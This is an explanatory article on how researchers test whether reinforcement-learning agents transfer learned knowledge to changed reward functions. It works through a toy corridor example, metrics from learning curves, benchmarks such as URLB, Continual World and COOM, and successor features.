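# Testing whether reinforcement-learning agents can transfer what they learned to changed goals

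## What it means to change an agent's goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Everything the agent acts on is called the environment. The method has produced programs that beat expert players at Go and poker, and others that control the plasma in fusion reactors, but it is slow. Jeen (2025) writes in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that a hard problem typically takes billions of interactions with the environment, and that in the usual setup the agent is trained and tested on the same single reward.

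Suppose someone then wants the agent to do something else in the same environment. Retraining it from scratch would be wasteful, because the environment still works as it did before and some of what the agent learned about it should still be useful. Researchers have built several tests to measure how much of that knowledge the agent can reuse, but they disagree about how to run them. A very small example can show where the disagreements come from.

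### A corridor of five cells

As an example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step. An episode, meaning one run from start to finish, ends when the agent enters cell 1 or cell 5. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives no reward.

The cell the agent occupies is the *state*, and left and right are its *actions*. The *dynamics* determine which state follows when the agent takes an action in a given state. For example, going right from cell 3 leads to cell 4, whatever the reward. In larger problems, the next state often depends partly on chance, and the dynamics give a probability for each possible next state. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state or step, and so defines the task. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in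 each state. Here the best policy is "always go right".

The *discount factor*, usually written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the agent has to wait for it. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives one step late counts for 0.9 of its value, and one that arrives two steps late counts for 0.81. Bossens and Sobey (2022), in *Lifetime Policy Reuse and the Importance of Task Capacity*, describe γ as the agent's patience. They also point out that researchers usually judge a trained agent on its undiscounted score, so γ is more a part of the solution method than of the task.

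The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the discounted total of reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For the best policy in the corridor, these values obey a simple rule, a case of what is known as the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = reward for the move + γ × (highest action value in the next state)

If the move ends the episode, the second term is zero, so we can work backwards from the end. Moving right from cell 4 is worth 1. Moving right from cell 3 is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and moving right from cell 2 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Moving left from cell 3 is a detour through cell 2, worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. Moving left from cell 2 ends the episode with no reward.

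If the reward moves to the other end, entering cell 1 gives a reward of 1 and entering cell 5 gives none. The original corridor, with the reward on the right, is the *source task* on which the agent trained, and the changed corridor is the *target task* on which a tester measures transfer.

| Cell and action | Leads to | Value, reward at right | Value, reward at left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, left | 1 (end) | 0 | 1 |
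| 2, right | 3 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 3, left | 2 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 3, right | 4 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 4, left | 3 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 4, right | 5 (end) | 1 | 0 |

### What stays true and what does not

The old policy is now wrong in every cell, so an agent that keeps following it scores 0 in every episode. This is worse than having no training, because an agent that moves at random from cell 3 reaches the left end half the time. Bossens and Sobey use the term *negative transfer* when earlier experience lowers performance on a new task.

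The action values transfer only slightly better. Four of the six have changed, and the other two match only by a coincidence of symmetry. Moving right from cell 2 was worth 0.81 because the agent would carry on to cell 5, and it is worth 0.81 now because the agent would turn round and come back. *Foundations for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from Google DeepMind (Wulfmeier, Byravan and colleagues, 2023), explains that values are fragile because a value function mixes together the dynamics, the agent's behaviour and the objective. When the objective changes, there is no simple way to remove the old one's contribution.

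The "leads to" column is the same for both tasks, so whatever the agent has learned of it should transfer. An agent that walked straight to the right end in every training episode has never seen what happens in cell 2 and has no knowledge of the left half of the corridor to transfer. Transfer therefore depends a good deal on what the agent did during training, even when the reward it received then doesn't matter.

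Whether an agent stores the dynamics at all depends on the kind of learning. A *model-free* method learns a policy or action values directly from experience and keeps no separate record of where actions lead. A *model-based* method learns to predict the next state, and often the reward too, and uses those predictions to choose actions. Q-learning, the standard model-free method for learning action values, adjusts the stored value of each action after taking it, towards the reward received plus γ times the highest stored value in the next cell. If a Q-learning agent starts in the corridor with the old values and always takes the highest-valued action, it will never find the new reward. The stored value of left from cell 2 is 0, and the stored value of right can shrink but never quite to 0, so the agent never takes the one step that earns the reward. It needs some random moves to find it. A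 model-based agent that has learned the "leads to" column and receives the new reward function can fill in the last column of the table without taking a step. However, Wulfmeier and colleagues note that planning with a model means evaluating it many times for each action, and that its errors can build up from step to step, whereas a policy needs only one evaluation. Some forms of knowledge fall in between, such as *successor features*, which summarise what a policy will meet in future separately from what those encounters are worth.

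### Changing the reward and changing something else

A target task can differ from a source task in several ways, including its reward. In Jeen's example, a smart thermostat is trained to hold a house at 22°C. If it must now hold the house at 18°C, the reward has changed. If it must instead hold an office block at 22°C, the dynamics have changed, because the office block warms and cools differently.

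The appearance of the environment can also change. *Reward as Observation* (2026) includes a test that changes only the colour palette of what the agent sees. The layout can change too, for example to a longer corridor or a start in cell 2. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that papers differ in which changes they allow. Some vary only the reward, for example by moving the goal, others vary only the layout, and others make only slight changes to the dynamics. Two papers that both report "transfer" may therefore have measured quite different things.

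Where only the reward changes, the formal statement is short. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, write the tasks as a family

{(S, A, p, p₀, r, γ) : r ∈ R}

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, p the dynamics, p₀ the distribution of starting states and γ the discount factor. Only r, the reward function, varies from one member to another, over some set R. For the two corridors, R has two members.

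Methods built for such a family depend on the parts that stay fixed. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) treats this as a serious limitation of earlier work on transfer between rewards, because those methods no longer apply when the dynamics change. The same limitation applies to the results discussed below, so a good score on changed rewards is not evidence that an agent can cope with changed dynamics, such as those of a robot with worn joints.

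Many test suites described as testing generalization do not change the reward. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) uses six standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, and varies physical parameters that affect the dynamics "instead of the goal or rewards". Procgen, a widely used set of arcade-style games, generates new levels from random seeds. An agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels and then plays levels drawn from the full range. The levels differ in appearance and layout, but what counts as success in a given game stays the same.

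*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) counted what varied in 55 environments. States varied in 42 of them (chiefly through the starting arrangement), appearance in 29, reward in 20 and dynamics in 19. Most environments varied several things at once. Ten varied only appearance and nine only states, but none varied only reward. The survey left out tests that allow further training on the target task, so the count probably understates researchers' interest in changed rewards. Still, Kirk and colleagues thought the gap was large enough to call for new benchmarks.

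Part of the reason is that redrawing a game or rearranging its objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Changing the reward needs little new simulation, but it raises a difficulty that Irpan and Song (2019) identified in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*. They argued that a benchmark should admit one policy that is optimal on every training and test task. Repainting the corridor meets this condition because going right is still best, but moving the reward does not. Suppose a policy sees only the cell number, always reaches one end or the other, and reaches the right end with probability p. It scores p when the reward is on the right and 1 − p when the reward is on the left, so its average is one half for any p, and training cannot improve it.

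Irpan and Song propose giving the policy whatever information it needs to pick the best action. One can add the task to the state, so that the agent sees "cell 3, reward on the left" instead of "cell 3", or let the policy infer the task from its past observations and actions. Hidden changes in the dynamics raise the same problem, as in their example of a simulated robot that cannot sense a change in gravity. Anyone who changes the reward therefore has to decide how the agent will learn of the change, and that decision strongly affects what the test measures.

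### Four choices in designing a test

Even with the dynamics fixed, the set R may contain every possible reward function or only a narrow family. One common family rewards the agent for reaching a chosen state. This suits *goal-conditioned policies*, which take a description of the goal as an extra input. The test is easier when the target rewards resemble those seen in training. An agent trained with rewards at both ends of the corridor faces a much easier test than one trained with rewards only at the right end.

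When the goal changes, the designer may give the agent the whole new reward function, a sample of states with their rewards, the state to reach, an instruction in words, or nothing. Opinions differ on how much of this information is fair to give. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) count an externally supplied task label as privileged information because it can guide the choice of behaviour. They also count a signal that one task has ended and another has begun. They would allow an instruction that conveys a desired outcome without exposing such a label. By that standard, the designer could tell the agent "go to the left end" but not "this is task 2", even if the agent behaves identically after either.

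Tests also differ in how much experience or computation they allow before scoring. They range from *fine-tuning*, where the agent may continue training on the target task, to *zero-shot* tests, which allow no further training. "Zero-shot" has more than one meaning. For Jeen, it means that the agent must cope within its first episode, without practice. Di Ventura and colleagues also forbid explicit planning and substantial computation, reasoning that planning, like fine-tuning, produces policies that the agent had not already encoded. The model-based agent in the corridor meets Jeen's condition but not theirs, because it recomputes its values before taking a step.

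Wulfmeier and colleagues list three principal measures of transfer: initial performance on the target task, the amount of new data the agent needs to reach a given level, and performance at the end of training. Each is hard to interpret without a comparison. If an agent scores 1 on the left-hand reward after a hundred episodes of practice, that is little evidence of transfer, because an agent with no earlier training would very likely score 1 after the same practice. The natural references are an agent that starts from nothing with equal practice, and a *top-line*, the score of an agent trained directly on the target task.

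Some studies of generalization instead report the gap between training and test scores, but Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on it. In the corridor, the random policy scores one half on both tasks, so its gap is zero, which looks like perfect generalization. If the reward were 10 at the left end but had been 1 at the right end, the gap would be even less informative because the two scores would be on different scales.

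The main kinds of test answer these questions differently. The table gives typical arrangements, and individual suites depart from them.

| Kind of test | What the agent receives about the new goal | What it may do before scoring | Common comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the new goal | Rewards as it acts | A fixed amount of further training | An untrained agent with equal practice |
| New reward stated | The reward function, or samples of it | Select a policy, without training | A top-line |
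| Situation named | A state to reach | Act at once | Other methods with the same training data |
| Goal left to discover | Only what its own actions reveal | Explore for a few steps or episodes | An agent that knows the goal |
| Puzzle with a reusable rule | A new puzzle, sometimes with examples | Varies widely | Other solvers of the same puzzle |
| Unannounced change | No signal that the reward has moved | Keep acting, and perhaps learning | Its own score before the change |
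| Ability against pursuit | A setting where two goals, aligned in training, come apart | Act at once | How often it pursues each goal |

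## Tests that let the agent train on the new goal

Some tests let the agent train on the target task for a fixed time, receiving the new rewards as it acts, and measure how fast it improves. These tests suit cases where the agent can keep learning after its goal changes. If a company moves a robot from stacking boxes to sorting them, for example, a clumsy first hour may not matter much, and the company mostly wants to know how much practice the earlier training will save.

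In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) add a practical reason for letting agents train on the new goal, which is that nearly every method allows fine-tuning. Only goal-conditioned agents could be tested on reaching goals without practice.

The designer still has to decide whether to count the time spent training on the source task. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, think this depends on the purpose. If a person picks an easy task as a stepping stone to a hard one, the time spent on the easy task should count. If the agent was already trained for some earlier job, that time has been spent regardless, and only practice on the target task matters. Most of the methods they surveyed relied on a person to choose the source task, yet were evaluated without counting the time spent training on it.

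### Five measures from two learning curves

A learning curve plots an agent's score against the amount of training it has had. Taylor and Stone describe five ways to compare the curves of agents with and without earlier training, three of which match the measures that Wulfmeier and colleagues list. The five can give conflicting results. Suppose, for example, that both agents train on the target task for 100,000 steps and that the highest possible score is 100.

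| Steps on the target task | 0 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the new agent | 0 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| Score of the pretrained agent | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If we join the points with straight lines, the pretrained agent averages 61 over the whole period and the new agent averages 51. We use the average in place of total reward, which is the area under the curve.

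| Measure | Definition | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Jumpstart | Difference in score before any training on the target task | Pretrained agent ahead by 40 |
| Time to threshold | Training needed to reach a chosen score | For a score of 40, none against 40,000 steps; for 80, the pretrained agent never gets there and the new agent needs 70,000 |
| Asymptotic performance | Difference in the level at which the scores settle | Pretrained agent behind by 20 |
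| Total reward | Area under the learning curve | Pretrained agent ahead, 61 to 51 on average |
| Transfer ratio | (area with transfer − area without) ÷ area without | 10 ÷ 51, or about 0.20 |

Changing the threshold alone reverses the result, and so does lengthening the test. If both agents stay at their final levels, their total rewards are equal after 150,000 steps, and the transfer ratio is about −0.07 after 200,000. Counting the steps spent on source training can matter as much. If the pretrained agent spent 50,000 steps on its source task, it needed 50,000 steps in all to reach a score of 40, while the new agent needed only 40,000.

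Taylor and Stone point out another weakness of the transfer ratio. Adding a constant to every reward changes the ratio, although multiplying every reward by a constant does not. An extra 100 points for each agent in the example would cut the ratio from 0.20 to 0.07, even though both agents would behave exactly as before. Asymptotic performance can be hard to measure because it can be hard to tell when an agent has stopped improving. Taylor and Stone therefore recommend reporting several measures.

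Researchers can also report the comparison as a curve. Alam, Naghizadeh and Hoelzle (2023), in *An advantage based policy transfer algorithm for reinforcement learning*, propose a relative measure that they recalculate at each evaluation during target training. For the scores above, such a measure would at first show the pretrained agent ahead, reach zero at 60,000 steps and then show it behind.

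### When earlier training slows learning

In these tests, *negative transfer* means that the agent does worse than one trained from scratch with the same practice. In the example, negative transfer appears in asymptotic performance but not in jumpstart, so researchers who report negative transfer need to name the measure.

Training on one task can severely impair an agent's ability to learn another. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) tested two standard learning algorithms, SAC and PPO, in Meta-World, a suite of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Starting from nothing, each algorithm learned to push an object past a wall with a success rate near 1 within 3 million steps. When first trained for 3 million steps to sweep an object into a hole, both completely failed to learn the pushing task in another 3 million steps.

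Ahn and colleagues conclude that the agents' trouble with the pushing task depends on which task came before it. They tried four published remedies for loss of plasticity, in which long training damages a neural network and leaves it less able to learn anything, but success on the pushing task stayed far below the level reached by agents trained from scratch. The agents also did much better on a third task, closing a window, which is hard to explain if the networks had lost their general ability to learn.

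They then ran 780 experiments with two tasks each, drawn from 24 tasks that an agent can learn from scratch. PPO generally showed more negative transfer than SAC. With SAC, tasks that involve sliding a plate rarely showed negative transfer, whether they came first or second. Pushing tasks did little harm to learning the next task but were hard to learn after other tasks, while sweeping tasks showed negative transfer in both positions. A score for one ordered pair of tasks is therefore a poor guide to the reverse order or to another algorithm.

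Their proposed method resets the networks that learn each new task and copies the finished behaviour into a separate network, which stores all the tasks. This removes the interference but gives up most of the chance of learning the new task faster. Alam and colleagues try to keep that benefit by letting the source policy guide the new one only where it seems useful. In each state, their algorithm compares the source policy's action with the current policy's action, using its latest estimates of value on the target task. The pull towards the source policy is proportional to e^(A_S − A_T), where A_S and A_T are the estimated advantages of the two actions over the average for that state. If the source policy's action looks much worse, the pull falls almost to zero. In tests on twelve variations of three simulated bodies, the method beat existing transfer methods on most of the tasks and did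 about as well as learning from scratch where the source knowledge was misleading. However, the value estimates can be wrong early in training, when guidance would be most useful.

### Pretraining without any reward

The source tasks described so far had their own rewards. In the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB), which Laskin and colleagues released in 2021, the agent first explores without a task. The benchmark uses three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm.

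1. The agent controls one body for up to 2 million steps. It receives no task reward and makes up its own, for example a reward for reaching unfamiliar states.
2. The tester copies the trained networks and empties the agent's store of past experience.
3. The copy trains for 100,000 steps on one task reward. Each body has four of these. The walker must stand, walk, run or flip, and the arm must reach one of four positions.
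4. The tester divides the final score by the score of a standard algorithm that trained on that task for 2 million steps. A result near 100% on the tasks would count as solving the benchmark.

Steps 2 to 4 start again from the same pretrained networks for each task. The body and its physics stay the same, so the test isolates the change in reward fairly well. Laskin and colleagues ran it both with exact coordinates as input and with camera images, to separate learning to act from learning to see.

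The comparison covered eight methods in three families. *Knowledge-based* methods reward the agent for reaching states it predicts badly. *Data-based* methods reward it for spreading its visits widely across states, and *competence-based* methods reward it for learning skills that are easy to tell apart. The best methods reached 40–70% of the reference score. No competence-based method had the best average on any task.

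Some results were discouraging for pretraining in general. When the input was coordinates, an agent that started with random networks and got the same 100,000 steps of practice was competitive with most of the pretrained agents. Pretraining helped more when the input was images, which suggests that it helped partly by teaching agents to interpret them. In 9 of 18 comparisons, performance after fine-tuning stayed level or fell as pretraining grew longer. Laskin and colleagues saw this as potentially the biggest drawback of the methods and suggested that better fine-tuning might fix part of it. One possible cause is that each agent began fine-tuning with action values learned for its invented reward, and such values transfer poorly when the reward changes.

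These results are for methods from 2021. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) instead used the reward-free phase to train a world model, a network that predicts the results of the agent's actions. The agent then adapted this model to each task and used it to plan. *SEMDICE* (2025) used the same protocol, with 2 million steps of pretraining and 100,000 of fine-tuning, to test a newer method for spreading visits evenly over states, and concluded that this is a desirable aim for pretraining.

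A short budget favours any head start, so an advantage after 100,000 steps might disappear with more practice. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) tested much longer budgets. Its agents pretrained on goals they set for themselves and then practised on a fixed set of 2,048 environments. They stayed ahead of agents trained from scratch for budgets of up to 1 billion steps. They also beat agents pretrained with DIAYN, one of the competence-based methods in URLB. The lead held for both the average return and the 20th percentile, so it did not come only from the easier environments.

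### One task after another

A deployed agent's goal may change many times. *Continual reinforcement learning* studies agents that learn a sequence of tasks, and much of this research concerns *forgetting*, the loss of skill on earlier tasks. In *Continual World*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) argued that the field had neglected *forward transfer*, the effect of earlier tasks on later ones. Their benchmark trains the agent on ten Meta-World tasks in sequence, such as hammering a nail, closing a tap and unplugging a peg, for 1 million steps each. A longer version, CW20, goes through the ten tasks twice. The objects on the table change along with the reward, so the benchmark doesn't isolate changes of goal.

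For each task, forward transfer is

FT = (A − B) / (1 − B)

where A is the agent's average success rate while it trains on that task in the sequence, and B is the average for an agent that trains on that task alone. If the scores in the earlier example were success rates, A would be 0.61 and B would be 0.51, and FT would be about 0.20. The formula resembles the transfer ratio but divides by the room left for improvement. It cannot exceed 1, but it has no comparable lower limit. With B = 0.9 and A = 0.45, it gives −4.5, so one task that is easy to learn from scratch can drag down the average for a whole sequence.

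Wołczyk and colleagues also estimated how much transfer a good method should achieve. They trained agents on pairs of tasks, found which earlier task helped each task in the sequence most, and averaged the results. This gave 0.46 for CW20, and the methods they tested fell well short of it. An agent could in principle exceed 0.46 by combining knowledge from several tasks.

| Method | Treatment of earlier learning | Final success rate over all tasks | Forward transfer |
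|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Keeps training the whole network | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| PackNet | Freezes the weights that earlier tasks need | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| EWC | Penalises changes to important weights | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| L2 | Penalises changes to all weights equally | 0.43 | −0.71 |
| Perfect Memory | Goes on training with all past experience | 0.12 | −1.34 |

Agents trained with plain fine-tuning forgot nearly everything, yet no method had higher forward transfer. EWC and L2 preserved old skills but slowed learning. But forgetting can also limit transfer. When Wołczyk and colleagues placed an unhelpful task between a useful source task and its target, the benefit shrank, even for PackNet. Transfer was also lower on the second pass through the ten tasks than on the first, although one would expect familiarity to help.

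Part of the shortfall arose because the agent emptied its store of experience at each change of task and began again with random actions. Learning from those random actions could undo useful behaviour, and transfer was sometimes poor even when the second task was identical to the first. Transfer between identical tasks improved when the agent kept its stored experience or explored with its current policy.

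More recent results on the first ten tasks are worse. In *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), forward transfer was −0.12 for fine-tuning and −0.09 for PackNet, measured against an agent that resets its network for each task. In 2021, fine-tuning had scored 0.32 on the same ten tasks. PackNet's average success rate was only 0.29 in the newer experiments, so the two set-ups probably differ in important ways. At the least, fine-tuning can produce either positive or negative forward transfer on these tasks.

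Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark mainly measures the reuse of network features and does not test whether an agent can combine whole behaviours. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) addresses this by ending its sequence of tasks with one composed of earlier tasks. It measures forward transfer only on that final task, as how fast the agent learns it relative to learning it from scratch.

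### Successive tasks with opposed objectives

Two tasks can also call for opposite behaviour. *COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023) trains an agent on sequences of tasks in the first-person video game Doom. One scenario rewards the agent for hiding from enemies, and a later one rewards it for hunting them. Another rewards staying on a safe platform, while several others require constant movement. The agent is told which task it is on and trains for 200,000 steps on each. Success is scored from 0, the level of a random agent, to 1, the level of a standard agent trained until it stops improving.

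For comparison, Tomilin and colleagues made sequences in which the agent always has to shoot enemies and only the surroundings and the enemies' appearance vary. With four tasks, changing the objective seemed to reduce forward transfer, from 0.32 to −0.01 for fine-tuning and from 0.40 to −0.24 for PackNet. With eight tasks, the difference mostly disappeared. Fine-tuning scored 0.28 when the objective stayed the same and 0.23 when it changed, while PackNet scored 0.19 and 0.25.

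Conflict between objectives does not seem to explain the poor four-task results. The four-task sequence leaves out both the hiding and platform scenarios, and the most sharply opposed goals occur only in the eight-task sequence, where fine-tuning and PackNet both had positive transfer. Tomilin and colleagues attribute transfer in COOM mainly to navigation but also to recognising objects, and an agent needs both skills whether it is chasing enemies or avoiding them. However, the scenarios also differ in layout and available actions, so these averages cannot show how much reversing the goal alone affects transfer.

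### Practising other rewards in advance

If the designer knows which goals may come later, the agent can start preparing for them while still training on the source task. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) presents a method for doing this without extra interaction with the environment. The agent always acts to earn the source reward, but it records measurements such as speed and posture, which it can use to calculate what the same movement would have earned under another reward. Its networks receive the reward as an extra input, so they can learn a different behaviour for each one. By default, about half of the training updates use the source reward.

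The method is mainly meant to improve learning on the source task, but Nauman and colleagues also tested transfer. They used eight tasks from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot: crawl, stand, walk, run, stair, slide, pole and hurdle. An agent trained for 1 million steps on one task and then for 500,000 steps on another, keeping its policy and value networks. It began exploring the second task with its existing policy, which avoids the random start that hurt transfer in Continual World. The comparison agent went through the same two stages but learned only from the source task's reward in the first. For each pair of tasks, Nauman and colleagues calculated the area under each agent's learning curve on the target task, then subtracted the comparison agent's area from the reward-conditioned agent's. They ran each pair with ten random seeds.

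Eight tasks give 56 ordered pairs of source and target. The stair and slide tasks have the same reward function and differ only in the ground the robot must cross, so transferring between them in either direction changes the environment but not the goal. Nauman and colleagues therefore excluded those two pairs from their totals, which left 54.

Practising the other rewards improved learning on 74% of these pairs (about 40). The average gain in area was 5%, and individual results ranged from a 12% loss to a 25% gain. Both agents had trained on the source task, so these figures measure the value of the additional rewards and do not show whether either agent learned faster than a new one would have. The reward-conditioned agent had also practised the target reward during source training, so the test provides little evidence about goals that nobody foresaw.

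Nauman and colleagues cannot fully explain the variation between pairs. Many pairs change the layout as well as the reward. For example, the walking task takes place in an empty scene, while the pole task has obstacles. The robot senses only its own body and cannot see the obstacles, so slow learning on such a pair may be due to the new surroundings as much as to the new goal.

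## Tests that state the new reward and allow no training

The tests described so far let the agent practise the new goal. A stricter kind of test gives the agent the new reward function, or a sample of states with their rewards, and scores its behaviour straight away. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) argue for this kind of test. They want agents that can act at once on a description of any task in their environment, such as an order to fetch one object while avoiding a certain area. An agent that has explored its environment thoroughly has already seen what its actions do, so in principle it shouldn't need more experience to carry out such an order.

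Touati and colleagues consider the existing alternatives inadequate because a model-based agent has to plan again whenever the reward changes, and a goal-conditioned agent cannot use a reward spread over many states.

Their definition of zero-shot reinforcement learning has two stages. The agent first observes transitions (a state, an action and the next state) without rewards and learns a compact summary of the environment. It then receives a reward function and must produce a good policy using only elementary computation. Ideally, this policy would score about as well as one trained on the same transitions with rewards included.

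The word "compact" rules out listing every possible reward function to some precision, learning the best policy for each and looking up the answer. Such a list would be impossibly long in any realistic environment, so a practical method has to exploit relations between tasks. For example, learning to get from a to b and from b to c should help with getting from a to c.

Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, describes the score in these tests as an average return over a distribution of rewards and starting states. The tester chooses this distribution, and the agent's designers usually don't know it during training. The two main studies below use 13 tasks and 45 reward functions, respectively.

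### Separating where a policy goes from what it earns

The main methods build on the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For a fixed policy π, it records how often the agent will enter each state in future, with later visits discounted:

M^π(s, a, s′) = expected sum, over t = 0, 1, 2, …, of γ^t × (1 if step t + 1 leads into s′, otherwise 0)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. Suppose the policy in the corridor is "always go right". If the agent first goes left from cell 3, it enters cells 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn, and these visits have weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. The full successor representation is as follows.

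| Cell and action | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 3, left | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 3, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4, left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 4, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table contains no rewards. To find an action value, we multiply each entry in the row by the reward for entering that cell and add up the results. If we treat M as a matrix and the rewards as a column of numbers r, this is

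Q = M r

When a reward of 1 is in cell 5, the last column gives the action values the agent learned in the source task. If the reward moves to cell 1, the first column immediately gives the new values.

However, these are the values of "always go right", not of the best policy for the new reward, and only one of them is above zero. An agent that takes the highest-valued action will correctly go left from cell 2. In cell 3, both actions have a value of 0, because an agent following the old policy would turn round after a first step to the left. A single successor representation therefore lets an agent evaluate an old policy on any new reward, but this may not be enough to find a good policy.

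### Successor features and stored policies

A table with one column per state is impractical for a robot whose joints can take any angle. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the states with a short list of *features*, written φ. A feature is a number that describes a step, such as whether the agent picked up a certain object. They assume that every reward of interest is a weighted sum of the features:

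r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

The dot means that we multiply each feature by its weight in the list w and add up the results. The *successor features* ψ^π(s, a) are the expected discounted sums of the features when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the features of successive steps, then

Q^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ · w + γ φ₂ · w + γ² φ₃ · w + …] = ψ^π(s, a) · w

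because w is the same at every step and comes outside the sum. The successor features depend on the dynamics and the policy, and w depends on the goal. Barreto and colleagues compare this to a firm whose production line stays much the same while the prices of its goods vary. New prices change only w. The agent can learn ψ much as it would learn action values, with features in place of rewards, and it can estimate w from observed rewards by regression.

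To choose good actions as well as evaluate old policies, the agent stores several policies and combines them by *generalized policy improvement*. In each state, it evaluates every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value:

π(s) = the action a with the highest value of ψ^πᵢ(s, a) · w for any stored policy πᵢ

If the stored values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state. If each stored value is off by at most ε, the combined policy can do worse than the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

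Suppose the agent in the corridor has two features. The first is 1 when the agent enters cell 1 and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 when it enters cell 5 and 0 otherwise. The agent has stored two policies, "always go left" and "always go right".

| Cell and action | ψ for "always go left" | ψ for "always go right" |
|---|---|---|
| 2, left | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2, right | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.81) |
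| 3, left | (0.90, 0) | (0, 0.73) |
| 3, right | (0.73, 0) | (0, 0.90) |
| 4, left | (0.81, 0) | (0, 0.81) |
| 4, right | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The source task has w = (0, 1). When the reward moves to the left end, w becomes (1, 0). The highest value in cell 3 is now 0.90, for going left under "always go left", so the agent walks to the left end without any training.

In that case the agent had already stored the right policy. Suppose instead w = (−1, −1), so both ends carry a penalty. Each stored policy leads straight to a penalty and is worth −0.90 from cell 3. In cell 2, going left is worth −1 under both policies and going right is worth −0.81, so the agent turns back. It turns back in cell 4 for the same reason. The agent therefore stays in the middle of the corridor forever and never incurs a penalty, which is the best possible behaviour and one that neither stored policy produces.

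The method fails if the features cannot express the new reward. Suppose the agent now earns 1 each time it enters cell 3. Both features are 0 there, so the regression gives w = (0, 0), every action has a value of 0 and the agent has no basis for choosing. Adding a third feature, equal to 1 on entering cell 3, solves the problem without any new policies. The agent then repeatedly steps out of cell 3 and back in, although either stored policy alone would leave the cell and never return.

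Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the agent loses compared with the best policy for the new task, provided that each stored policy was optimal for its own task:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance from w to the nearest stored weights + ε)

Here φ_max is the largest possible length of the feature vector. The bound expresses the idea that an agent should do well on a task similar to one it has solved, but as a numerical guarantee it can be very weak. In the corridor, φ_max is 1 and 2/(1 − γ) is 20. If both weights lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound is informative only when the new weights are within 0.05 of a stored set.

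### Experiments with stored policies

In the first of two experiments by Barreto and colleagues, an agent crossed four rooms to reach a goal and could pick up objects of three classes on the way. The reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, for a sequence of 250 tasks. One version of the agent was given features that predict the rewards exactly, while others learned their features from data that a plain Q-learning agent collected during the first 20 tasks.

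All versions earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning. The agents with learned features reached good performance sooner than the one with exact features. Barreto and colleagues suggest this is because the learned features were active in most places and so gave the agent more to learn from. However, the test allowed training, since the agents had to work out each new w from the rewards they received and kept learning during each task.

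The second experiment comes closer to one. A simulated arm with two joints had to reach one of 12 targets, but the agent trained on only four. It received the correct w for each task. While it trained on one target, its score also improved on all the others, including the eight it never trained on. But its features were the negated distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already built the test goals into the agent. The result is good evidence that stored policies can combine to serve new goals, but little evidence about goals the designers did not foresee.

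### One family of policies for any reward

A larger set of stored policies covers more tasks but takes longer to search. *Universal successor features* avoid the search by training a single network that takes w as an extra input and learns the best policy for each w. Di Ventura and colleagues note that this removes the error caused by storing too few policies, but that the network may be less accurate for weights that its training covered poorly. Someone still has to choose the features or a method for learning them.

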